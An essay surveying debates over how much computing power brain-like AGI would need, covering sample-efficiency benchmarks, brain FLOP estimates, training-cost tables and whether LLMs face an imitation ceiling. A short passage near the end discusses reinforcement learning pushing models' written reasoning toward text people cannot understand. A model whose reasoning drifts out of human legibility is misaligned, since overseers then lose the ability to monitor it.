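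People learn from far less text than language models do. Somebody who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about ten billion words, whereas developers now train models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millidge saw two possible explanations. The brain may make up for scarce data with a very large number of connections, or it may use a learning rule for which the amount of data matters much less. He leaned towards the second, partly because evolution had strong reason to favour learning from little experience, whereas AI developers had mostly been short of computing power. He also believes that better learning algorithms exist. So he agrees with Byrnes more than the quotation suggests, though he saw no fundamental obstacle to reaching AGI by scaling up current methods.

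Kevin Nejad and colleagues at the University of Oxford modelled the layers of the cortex and concluded that they may suit self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its own input, as LLMs do in pretraining. Byrnes can accept the finding, since he also thinks that the cortex learns by prediction. A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, the group of regions that includes the striatum, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and expects AGI to be an LLM with something extra added. Replying to a similar suggestion, Byrnes said that AI researchers already know and use what regions outside the cortex contribute, such as temporal-difference learning. He thinks that what they are missing is in the cortex.

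### One insight or twenty

An undiscovered algorithm could also be a collection of separate innovations. One commenter supposed, for the sake of argument, that the brain combines twenty. The genome has ample room to encode that many. Evolution works by small steps and tends to keep a change only if it helps, so each innovation should have been useful when it appeared. Researchers might then find them one at a time and get a somewhat better AI from each, which would make progress slower than Byrnes expects. The commenter acknowledged that one of the twenty might provide most of the value.

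Another reader replied with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in. "Useful" also means something different for an animal than for a company. A rat's brain serves the rat well, but a program with a rat's abilities would attract little notice next to an LLM. Byrnes relies on this difference. He does not deny that the brain has many essential parts, but he thinks a system missing some of them would impress nobody, so the intermediate steps would go almost unnoticed.

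### Two hours of Atari

If the brain's algorithm is much better, the advantage should show in performance. The usual measure is sample efficiency, and at first sight people do far better. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned from 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, and then played against itself for some 13,300 years.

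Researchers have since closed much of this gap in simpler games. The Atari 100k test lets a program practice for 100,000 moves in each of 26 old video games, starting each game with random weights. That is about two hours at normal speed, roughly as much practice as a professional tester had before setting the scores that now count as human level. Results are scaled linearly so that 0% matches random play and 100% matches the tester. DeepMind's DQN, which made Atari a standard test in 2015, trained on about 38 days of play per game.

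| Agent | Plans with a learned model | Mean of 26 games | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | yes | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | no | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | yes | 243% | 129% |

EfficientZero builds on MuZero. Its main addition is training to predict its own next hidden state, so it learns from every frame, not just the rare ones that bring points. The second version considers only a small sample of possible moves when it plans, and re-evaluates old experience with its current, better model. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") does no planning. It uses a larger network, trains on each remembered experience many times, and occasionally resets part of its weights so that early learning doesn't hold back later learning.

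A few very large wins pull up the means. EfficientZero V2 scores about 62,000 in Asterix against the tester's 8,500, but 100 in Private Eye against nearly 70,000. It beats the tester in 15 of the 26 games. In nine others, the tester beats every deep-learning agent in the comparison, mostly in games where points are rare and a player has to explore for a long time before earning any.

Still, a program that starts untrained now matches an adult in more than half the games after the same two hours of play. Taken at face value, this puts existing algorithms level with the brain, at least on narrow tasks. Byrnes objects to counting only the real play, since these agents also learn from imagined or replayed games. His example is AlphaZero, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, he would still consider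 the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. People can practise mentally too, but they pay little attention to anything else while doing so, so mental practice replaces experience rather than adding to it.

### What people bring to a new game

The Atari tester had also spent a lifetime learning about ladders, keys and monsters. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps by removing the cues that people rely on from a simple platform game, one kind at a time. One version replaced the meaningful objects with plain blocks. Others added distracting blocks, used textures to hide which surfaces could be walked on, made things that worked alike look different, or rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. When they hid the main object cues together, the time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Players wandered almost at random,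 and many reported that they had memorised what to do.

The researchers tested a curiosity-driven learning program on a smaller game of the same kind. Most of these changes barely affected it, because it had never used the cues. Only the loss of visual similarity slowed it down. Even in the hardest version, people still knew that objects persist and that actions have effects, so the experiment probably understates how much prior knowledge helps them.

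Tsividis and colleagues tried the reverse in 2021 and gave the knowledge to a machine. Their agent, EMPA, starts with built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It writes its theory of a game as a small program and revises it by Bayesian inference, which favours theories that best predicted the events so far. It explores to resolve its uncertainties and plans by running the program forward. In 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as fast as people, within minutes. Bayesian inference and search are old methods, so in simple games the right prior knowledge is enough to reach human speed without an undiscovered learning rule. But the programmers wrote that knowledge in by hand, so EMPA doesn't explain how a brain acquires it.

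The most striking results concern ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. At each step, an agent gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people need the first time they play. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the partly hidden games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. For those few months, the benchmark looked like good evidence that LLMs don't learn the way people do.

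Scores then jumped, at first without anyone retraining a model. Zeng and colleagues changed only the procedure around the model. Their system has the LLM decide what the objects are, write the rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened, and plan by running it. This is close to what EMPA does, except that the concepts come from the LLM's training rather than from a programmer. The system reached 99% on the public games using two Claude models, the second of which replayed any game on which the first scored below 80. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces another gain to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning, which had in effect been lost, and condense long histories.

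In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when its reasoning stayed available between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels and made up its own shorthand to keep track of each game. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% when its reasoning stayed available between moves.

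After this, Byrnes's side can no longer argue that only brains pick up an unfamiliar task from a little experience. But an LLM plays these games after training on trillions of words, much as Dubey's players played theirs after decades of life. The benchmark doesn't count the resources used in that earlier learning. The games are also small and orderly. The model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it keeps nothing from the games once its notes are gone.

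### Prior knowledge or a better algorithm

An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 uses evidence of this kind to argue, against Byrnes, that most of the sample-efficiency gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already had nearly two decades of training in seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, while the network she is compared with starts from random weights. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a leading LLM reads, but she has also been looking at the world all that time. The essay estimates the useful output of the eyes at 12 million bits per second. In 200 million waking seconds, that comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

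Byrnes answered in the comments that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except where sight matters directly, and that the same is true of deafblind people. He estimates that more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory input is visual, so if the amount of visual data explained human intelligence, blindness should impair it far more than it does.

The author also credits the brain's size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that an LLM's prediction error L depends on its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D roughly as follows:

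L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A larger network can therefore reach the same error with less text, but the formula limits how much less. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants in 2024 and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, going from ten trillion parameters to the brain's 150 trillion lowers the error by less than 0.01. Cutting the text from 15 trillion tokens to a child's 100 million raises it by about 2.4, which more than doubles it. Both teams worked with far smaller networks, so the exact figures are unreliable at this scale, but size alone clearly can't make up for so few words. Either the child's other experience makes up for most of the missing text, or the brain follows a different law, as Millidge suspected.

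The author agrees that LLM training leaves room for better algorithms. It has no counterpart to the way Dreamer and EfficientZero practise inside a learned model, and text has been so plentiful that developers had little reason to use it sparingly. Lee and colleagues (2026) found that even meaningless data can give a network a head start. Before any text, they trained a transformer on 160 million tokens of grid patterns, each generated by a different random rule that it had to work out to predict what came next. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and did better than a network that had begun with ten times as many tokens of web text. This also supports the view that evolution supplied the brain's head start, because a short recipe for drawing random rules can produce such data and would fit easily into a genome. But most of the methods the author surveys save data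 by doing more computation on each example, so a learner that needs little experience may still need a great deal of hardware.

Byrnes replied that sample efficiency was never his main reason for expecting AGI to need little computing power. That expectation rests on his estimate of how much computing the brain does. For driving, he proposed a fairer comparison with humans, in which a general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get thirty hours of lessons in a real car. He argued that no existing program would then drive like a person, because if one could, somebody would have taken that route instead of the much harder one that Waymo and Tesla took. He rejects a similar argument when others make it about AGI, but it is safer here because it concerns methods that are already public.

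The author granted that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but did not expect them to look exotic. The author thought driving is hard for AI partly because the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current hardware can hold about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the number of connections in the brain. The author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, trained on about two years of varied driving and with a few ordinary refinements, could learn to drive as well as a person.

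Byrnes conceded that it is coherent to see the brain as an enormous LLM with many connections and little training data. He rejects this view because the brain learns continually, does not imitate the way LLMs do in pretraining, and has cortical circuits that look nothing like transformer layers. These are arguments that the brain's algorithm is different, but whether it is also much better depends on where prior knowledge comes from. If the cortex starts out blank, as he believes, then a five-year-old has come to understand objects, causes and people from five years of experience, thanks to her learning algorithm. If evolution supplied that understanding, the algorithm could be quite ordinary.

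Game results can't settle whether a much better learning algorithm remains to be found, because the Atari agents start blank but each learn only one game, while the LLMs are already trained before they play. A better test would train a general learner on about as much experience as a child gets, then give the learner and the child tasks that are new to both. Byrnes's driving comparison is a test of this kind, and nobody has run it.

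## How much computing power it would need

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need little computing power because he thinks the human brain does less computing than most people suppose. He first estimates how fast a computer would have to be to run a finished system. He then uses that speed and the length of a human upbringing to estimate how much computation training would take.

### Counting spikes

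The speed estimate starts from a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered four methods, and Byrnes uses the one that counts signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, its spike reaches the synapses on its outgoing fibre, and each synapse makes the next neuron a little more or less likely to fire. A program that imitates this has to do some arithmetic for every arrival:

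FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

| | Carlsmith's range | Byrnes's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 |
| FLOP per spike at each synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Byrnes uses lower values for all three factors in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He traces the higher synapse count partly to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and partly to a calculation that assumed every neuron has the thousands of synapses found on the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He prefers the lower firing rate because the neurons that fire fastest are small and contribute few synapses.

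He estimates the arithmetic per spike from a model of how neurons combine their inputs. In a simplified version, synapses work in clusters of about ten on a neuron's branches. A cluster triggers a local spike only if all ten are active at once, and any one cluster is enough. A computer can check such conditions with much less than one FLOP per arriving spike, but he allows one because he suspects that synapses do other things too. A chip engineer objected in the comments that a synapse multiplies the incoming pulse by an adjustable strength and adds the result to a running total. That is the standard step in an artificial neural network, and it takes only two operations, so this disagreement barely affects the estimate.

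Byrnes then argues for a much bigger cut, perhaps a hundredfold, though he admits he does not justify that figure. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can do so far more slowly by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. Copying neurons one by one is like simulating the calculator. Some circuits of about 30 neurons, for example, do nothing but send a wave of activity round in a loop, and a programmer could replace each with one line of code for a sine wave. Byrnes also mentions the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. One programmer's exact software imitation of it strained a 3-gigahertz PC, while less exact ones had run well on the 25-megahertz machines of the 1990s.

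Nobody can check the size of this cut until somebody knows the algorithm. But Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he calls a very conservative upper bound, does not depend on the cut. His best guess, shown in the table, is ten times lower.

Other estimates are much higher. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸. Some of these are for emulating a brain in fine detail, so the top of the range is a weaker challenge to Byrnes than it appears. In 2008, for example, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. The researcher known as Davidad poses a stronger challenge to Byrnes. He argued for about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or a total of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷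 FLOP/s for what an AI with human parity would need five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects that many of them had a giant LLM in mind.

### One gaming card

The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card when Byrnes wrote in January 2023, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to his upper bound. He gave 75 per cent odds that one PC with this card could run an AGI with John von Neumann's ability at human speed. He gave 85 per cent odds that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. Both forecasts are for about three years after the method becomes widely known, when many people have worked on its efficiency, so they give little information about how much computing power the first version would need.

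The card must also hold the system's knowledge and read it quickly enough. At one byte per synapse, a brain would need 100 terabytes, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes (GB). Byrnes argues that the brain stores far less than its synapse count suggests. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly holds the kind of knowledge found in an LLM, such as grammar and celebrity gossip. GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB, and he thinks it contains a hundred times more of this knowledge than any person has. That leaves about 1 GB for that tenth and 10 GB for the whole cortex, or less than one bit per thousand synapses. As a check, he calculates that storing 10 GB over 25 years would take 100 bits every second, which he thinks is, if anything, too high.

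Research on how fast people act gives some support. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that a person typing 120 words a minute produces about 10 bits per second, and that the researcher Jieyu Zheng got the same figure for champion video-game players. At that rate, 25 years of output would fill only 1 GB. But people may well store more than they can express.

A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Compressed as plain text, those books would take up about 3 GB, and Peek may have memorised much more, since he could also recite from phone books. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB. He left his odds unchanged because he had already allowed room for error.

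The correction matters more than he suggests, since 100 GB is four times what the card can hold. The PC could keep the rest in its slower main memory, but only if the system needs just a small part of its knowledge at any moment. Byrnes argues that the brain works this way. People often see a resemblance only after a hint, so the brain evidently does not search all its memories with every thought. If all 100 GB did fit on the card, which reads 1,000 GB per second, the card could go through it ten times a second.

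Byrnes also ranked the ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss a principle that lets the brain run on little computing power, build AGI by brute force anyway, and still haven't found the principle years later. Unknown unknowns come second. The third is that his memory argument is badly mistaken and the synapses do have to be counted, in which case an AGI would need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory. The least likely is that people settle on a needlessly elaborate algorithm without noticing that only a small part of it is needed.

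### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world estimated the computing power needed to train a system, rather than just run it, by multiplying the brain's speed by the time it takes to grow up. She used Carlsmith's median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the basis of her "lifetime anchor". She then multiplied it by an inefficiency factor centred on 1,000, giving 10²⁷ FLOP. She gave this method only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019 and she reasoned that some rich company would already have trained such an AI if that were enough.

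In his reply, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike deep learning and that nobody yet knows how it works. In that case, no company could have run that algorithm, however much money it had.

Byrnes objected to the thousandfold factor on similar grounds. One of Cotra's reasons for it was that many AI models already need far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Byrnes replied that those models use other algorithms, and that a program that learned as the brain does should need about as much experience as a brain. Another reason was that artefacts usually take more energy to make and run than their natural counterparts. Byrnes answered that the estimate in FLOP already includes this extra energy use. On the hardware he had in mind, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw about 200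 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts, so multiplying by another thousand would count the same inefficiency twice. The argument also holds for better chips, since an H100, Nvidia's 2022 data-centre chip, draws about 700 watts at that speed, 35 times what a brain uses.

He thinks the factor should be far below 1 once people have spent a few years making the program efficient. The hundredfold saving from writing the algorithm directly, as in the calculator example, would apply to training too. He put the chance that a full training run would cost under $10 million at more than a quarter.

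By 2025 the claim was bolder: training would take a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. This is twice his best guess in the table above and a fifth of his upper bound, so it doesn't depend on the unexplained hundredfold cut either. It does depend on low values for all three of Carlsmith's factors and on an inefficiency factor of about 1.

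### Time and money

The table below shows how long four possible training runs would take at full speed, counting an H100 as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The large cluster is xAI's fleet of 550,000 Nvidia chips, as reported in The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 4, 2026* (2026), with every chip treated as an H100. The prices are scaled up from a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, which estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime of computation, would cost $200,000 in 2025, or $2.40 per H100-hour. The total rent is the same whether a few chips run for a long time or many run briefly.

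| Training run | One RTX 4090 | Ten H100s | 550,000 H100s | Rent for H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² FLOP (Byrnes, 2025) | 7.6 years | 23 days | 36 seconds | $13,000 |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (a lifetime, 2025 comment) | 114 years | 11 months | 9 minutes | $200,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (a lifetime, Cotra) | 380 years | 3.2 years | 30 minutes | $670,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Cotra, with her factor) | 380,000 years | 3,200 years | 21 days | $670 million |

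Nobody could fit a whole upbringing into 36 seconds, because much of learning has to happen in order. The last column of times is useful mainly for the bottom row, and even there 21 days is optimistic. The same newsletter reports that xAI was using only 11 per cent of its chips, and at that rate the run would take more than six months. Running the gaming card all year would use only about $400 of electricity, at 450 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

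Byrnes wrote that training might take "many months" on a single consumer card, or a couple of weeks on ten H100s or something similar. The second estimate roughly matches the table's 23 days, but the first is too short at the speed he gives for the RTX 4090, because a year on that card yields 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about an eighth of what he says the system needs. The two estimates are consistent only if the card also reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would bring the training time under eight months. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, by the engineer Jacob Cannell, does give that as the card's upper limit, but only for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which is nearly all that an LLM does. Whether a brain-like learner could work that way is one of the main points in dispute.

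Fitting 20 years of human learning into a two-week training run would also require a 520-fold speedup. Byrnes assumes "100+-fold", from faster chips, parallel work and avoiding the inefficiencies of human upbringing. At exactly a hundredfold, the run would take ten weeks. In 2021 he cited DeepMind's AlphaStar as a precedent. Its training took 10²³ FLOP over 14 days, and at the same rate a 10²⁴ FLOP lifetime would take 140 days, about 80 times human speed. But AlphaStar played many games in parallel, and Byrnes acknowledged that the comparison holds only if a brain-like algorithm can also be split up. The need for experience could also limit the speed if the system had to learn by handling real objects, because programmers can't speed up the physical world. Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual worlds to supply nearly all of the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end.

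### Cannell's thousand chips

Cannell accepts an estimate of about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second for the brain, but he argues that a graphics card couldn't do them at its advertised speed. A high-end chip can do roughly a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from its memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each number many times per fetch. LLM training achieves this by sending many passages of text through the same weights at once. A single mind processing one moment at a time uses each weight once and then needs a different one, so the arithmetic units stand idle. Cannell calculates that, at one byte per operation, it would take a hundred RTX 4090s just to read memory fast enough for 10¹⁴ operations per second.

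The brain's wiring makes this worse, because most possible connections between nearby neurons don't exist. A chip built for dense tables would fill the gaps with zeros and multiply them anyway. Cannell estimates that simulating the brain this way would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks training would take about a thousand GPUs, mainly because of memory.

The engineer who raised the point about synapses got a similar number with a different calculation. He counted 68 billion neurons with a thousand connections each and one byte per connection, which makes 68 terabytes. By his estimate, seventeen H100s could do the computation, but storing the weights would take about 960. He put the cost at $24 million for the chips and perhaps $50 million for the whole installation.

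Byrnes denied that a program has to store each synapse. A hundred neurons in a tiny column of cortex might do one job that a chip could do in a few steps. He also pointed out that existing networks handle language, speech and movement with 100 to 100,000 times less than 68 terabytes of memory.

Cannell's strongest reply is that networks trade off arithmetic against memory. A large, sparse network needs little arithmetic because it uses only a few of its connections at a time, while a small, dense one needs little memory but uses all its weights every time. Byrnes bases his arithmetic estimate on the sparse brain and his memory estimate on a compact LLM, and Cannell doubts that any program can meet both estimates.

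Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3 to test whether the brain's huge number of synapses saves it arithmetic. He guessed that the language areas use a tenth of the cortex's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds, which comes to 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He put a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10¹¹. If the synapses were there to save arithmetic, he argued, the brain should have needed less of it than GPT-3. Cannell put the GPT-3 figure nearer 8 × 10¹¹, which shrinks the gap from tenfold to less than fourfold, well within the error of such guesses. He added that the brain reaches its level of ability with perhaps a hundredth of the text. The comparison therefore does not clearly support a trade-off between synapses and arithmetic, but it is too rough to rule one out.

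Byrnes later conceded part of the point. He had confused the information a brain holds with its capacity to hold information, and he accepted that a learner needs plenty of spare capacity. The learner may have to track its confidence in an enormous number of small hypotheses, nearly all false, in case evidence for one builds up. He guesses that less than 1 per cent of the brain's activity serves this purpose and that the rest could run from a much smaller, compressed store. His estimate of the memory needed now depends on that share, which nobody has measured.

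*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that LLMs trained with as much arithmetic as a brain still fell short of one because their training used far fewer memory operations. Over 30 years, a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations and moves about as many bytes in and out of memory. Cannell estimates that training GPT-4 took around 10²⁵ FLOP but only about 10²² memory operations.

Allowing for all this, he estimates that human-level training would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on GPUs. On a thousand rented H100s, the low figure would take 12 days and cost $670,000, and the high one would take about three years and cost $67 million. If he is right, many companies and some universities could do the training, but a lone enthusiast with a gaming PC could not.

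### Traffic between neurons

Several critics say that counting arithmetic operations is the wrong way to measure the brain's computing power, because so much of what the brain does is move signals around. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* suggests using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer test that measures how many links of a large network a machine can follow each second. In a brain, a link is a connection between neurons, and a spike crossing it counts as one traversal. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, up to about ten times what the supercomputers of 2015 could manage. Renting that much communication capacity in 2015 cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

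In his 2021 essay, Byrnes replied that the test exaggerates the problem because it sends data between randomly chosen points, which in a large machine usually sit on different chips. Most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips shared a simulated brain, each would cover a cube about 13.5 millimetres across, and signals within that cube would stay on the chip. He estimated that the remaining traffic, from the long fibres and from the short ones that happen to cross a boundary, would be between 8 × 10⁹ and 1.6 × 10¹¹ TEPS, about three orders of magnitude below the brain's total. He warned that his two ways of counting the fibres that cross a boundary differed about seventeenfold. Most of the saving would remain even at the higher count.

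Short connections help less within a chip, where Cannell's memory limit still applies. In 2025 a commenter relayed a chatbot's calculation that an H100 limited by memory can follow about 2 × 10¹¹ links per second, so matching a brain would take 5,000 H100s. The commenter had not checked the figures, and the calculation assumed 10¹⁵ TEPS for the brain, which is above AI Impacts' range. At the bottom of that range, the same method gives 90 chips.

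*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) makes the most general version of this objection. It argues that the brain is a three-dimensional network of 86 billion neurons all working in parallel, while ordinary computers keep memory and processing apart, and that this mismatch creates barriers to AGI on conventional chips. It proposes hardware that works more like neurons and uses light. Byrnes thinks such arguments show only that copying the brain's wiring onto a GPU takes a lot of computing power, which he already believes. He thinks parts of that wiring exist only because neurons are slow, and that the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for delays that silicon doesn't have. The traffic objection is therefore strong against a simulated brain but much weaker against a program that uses the same principles, though no such program exists to test.

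### Is one lifetime the right amount?

A newly qualified engineer of 20 has used about 20 times as much brain computation as she will use in her first year of work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky estimated that training would take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of use, apparently by extrapolating from LLMs. Carl Shulman explains the difference by saying that brains are undertrained for their size. If the relationship Hoffmann and colleagues found between network size and training data in LLMs applied to the brain, a network that large would need millions of years of learning, far longer than a human lifetime.

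If Shulman is right, evolution had to make up for a short life with a big brain, and a programmer could instead train a smaller network for longer. The finished system would then need less computing power to run, but not necessarily less to train. According to Cannell's reading of the LLM results, performance depends mostly on total training compute and less on how developers divide it between network size and data. Byrnes thinks Shulman's account is slightly true at most. He sees no reason why a relationship found in transformers should apply to the cortex, and people's skills tend to level off with practice, which would be odd if the brain had as much unused capacity as the account implies.

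Another objection is that evolution did part of the brain's learning, so its computation should be counted too. Cotra's report put that at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would take the 550,000 chips nearly six trillion years. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader asked why anyone should anchor on a single lifetime rather than somewhere nearer to evolution's total. Another replied that both deserve some weight, with less for evolution because it was so wasteful. The first reader pointed out that evolution also had access to far more data than any individual.

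Byrnes replies that a small team could find the brain's innate learning rules and settings by trial and error. A thousand full-length runs at 2 × 10²² FLOP each would use as much compute as training GPT-4 and cost about $13 million, but he expects one or two full runs and many small experiments. He believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 only once at full size, after working out its settings on smaller models. His reply fails if a newborn's cortex already contains a great deal of knowledge.

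Even if all of Byrnes's figures are right for a mature program, the first working version could need far more compute. Byrnes answers that researchers run many more experiments on small machines than on giant ones. A university group with a promising algorithm might push it to human level on the hardware it already has before adapting the program to run on a huge cluster. But a group can do that only if the early program is already fairly efficient. Ryan Greenblatt expects early versions to need about a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, and thinks improving on that will take a while. Applied to the 3 × 10²³ FLOP lifetime in the table, his factor gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $200 million in rented compute. Ten H100s would take 950 years to do that much computation, and the large cluster about six days.

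## Whether language models would get there first

A compact algorithm that needs little computing power would matter much less if LLMs reached superintelligence before anybody found it. Byrnes is confident that they won't. He wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that nothing developers might add to LLMs will take them that far, "not soon, not ever", though he granted that he could be wrong. He declined to argue for this view there, but his account of where LLMs get their abilities supplies much of the argument.

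### The imitation ceiling

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes asks why an AI would produce an output that forms part of a skilful plan rather than some other output. Luck can't be the reason, because random outputs almost never add up to anything competent. For an LLM, he says, 99 per cent of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances, and 1 per cent is the training that follows pretraining. For a brain-like AGI, 99 per cent of the explanation would be that the output belongs to a plan the system wants to carry out, and it would want to because of the rewards it has received.

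The 99 per cent comes from an example that Byrnes calls somewhat made-up, in which a user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. He guesses the chance of a correct answer after each stage of training. The gains are easiest to compare in bits, where each bit doubles the chance.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
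| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining accounts for 156 of 164 bits, or 95 per cent. The shortfall from 99 per cent hardly matters, but the method of counting does. The count starts from random characters, which don't form words, so a large part of the 156 bits goes on spelling, grammar and the layout of a proof. A longer proof would add to pretraining's bits even if it were no harder to think of. A commenter under Byrnes's 2026 essay made a related objection. They argued that most of what an LLM absorbs is trivia, such as which pastry a certain bakery is famous for, whereas the ability to reason may take up very little room and matter far more. They noted that a whole reinforcement learning script fits into 500 lines of code. Byrnes said that in the big picture he basically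 agreed.

Byrnes argues that learning by imitation limits what LLMs can do. If an LLM owes its abilities to copying, it should do well where people have written a lot, and worse as a problem moves away from anything they have thought about. Reinforcement learning can take a program beyond human ability, as AlphaZero showed in chess and Go, but Byrnes thinks that in LLMs it mostly favours some of the patterns learned in pretraining over others. Mathematicians took about 200 years to develop number theory as far as the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. In his view, an LLM absorbs all of that by imitation, and reinforcement learning then changes it only a little.

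Byrnes also thinks LLMs can't build up new knowledge over long periods. A researcher who invents a concept uses it until it becomes second nature, then invents others on top of it. An LLM's weights don't change while it works, so it has to keep any new concept in its context window, the text it has in front of it. He expects an LLM to fail badly once that window contains many unfamiliar concepts that depend on one another. He doesn't believe that LLMs working in a sealed data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years, without human help, would found new sciences as a community of people might. This version of the ceiling allows for brilliant answers to single questions but limits how far one discovery can build on the last.

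### How much reinforcement learning adds

In July 2026 Byrnes returned to the premise that imitation explains most of what LLMs can do. He granted that reinforcement learning matters a great deal, but wrote that imitation matters far more.

One of Byrnes's arguments is that reinforcement learning may add very little information to a model. Pretraining corrects the model at every fragment of text, while reinforcement learning with automatic checks may give a single result for an answer thousands of words long. He reckons that even if half the computing power went into reinforcement learning, it might contribute only 0.01 per cent of the information the model gains from training. A reader asked why companies would then use a fifth of their computing power on it. Byrnes answered that the small change makes models much better at what companies care about, and that nobody knows a cheaper way to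 get it, except by copying a model that already has it.

Byrnes also looks at the reasoning that LLMs write out before they answer. Models trained on human text will write readable reasoning at first, but the reward usually depends on the answer alone, so enough reinforcement learning should push the reasoning towards text that people can't understand. The reasoning has become strange in places, but people can still mostly follow it. A commenter objected that familiar words can carry unfamiliar thinking, as when a chess master explains an insight. Byrnes agreed and settled for a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning has not totally transformed these models. Human learning can bring a larger change, since a number theorist's notes would baffle her teenage self.

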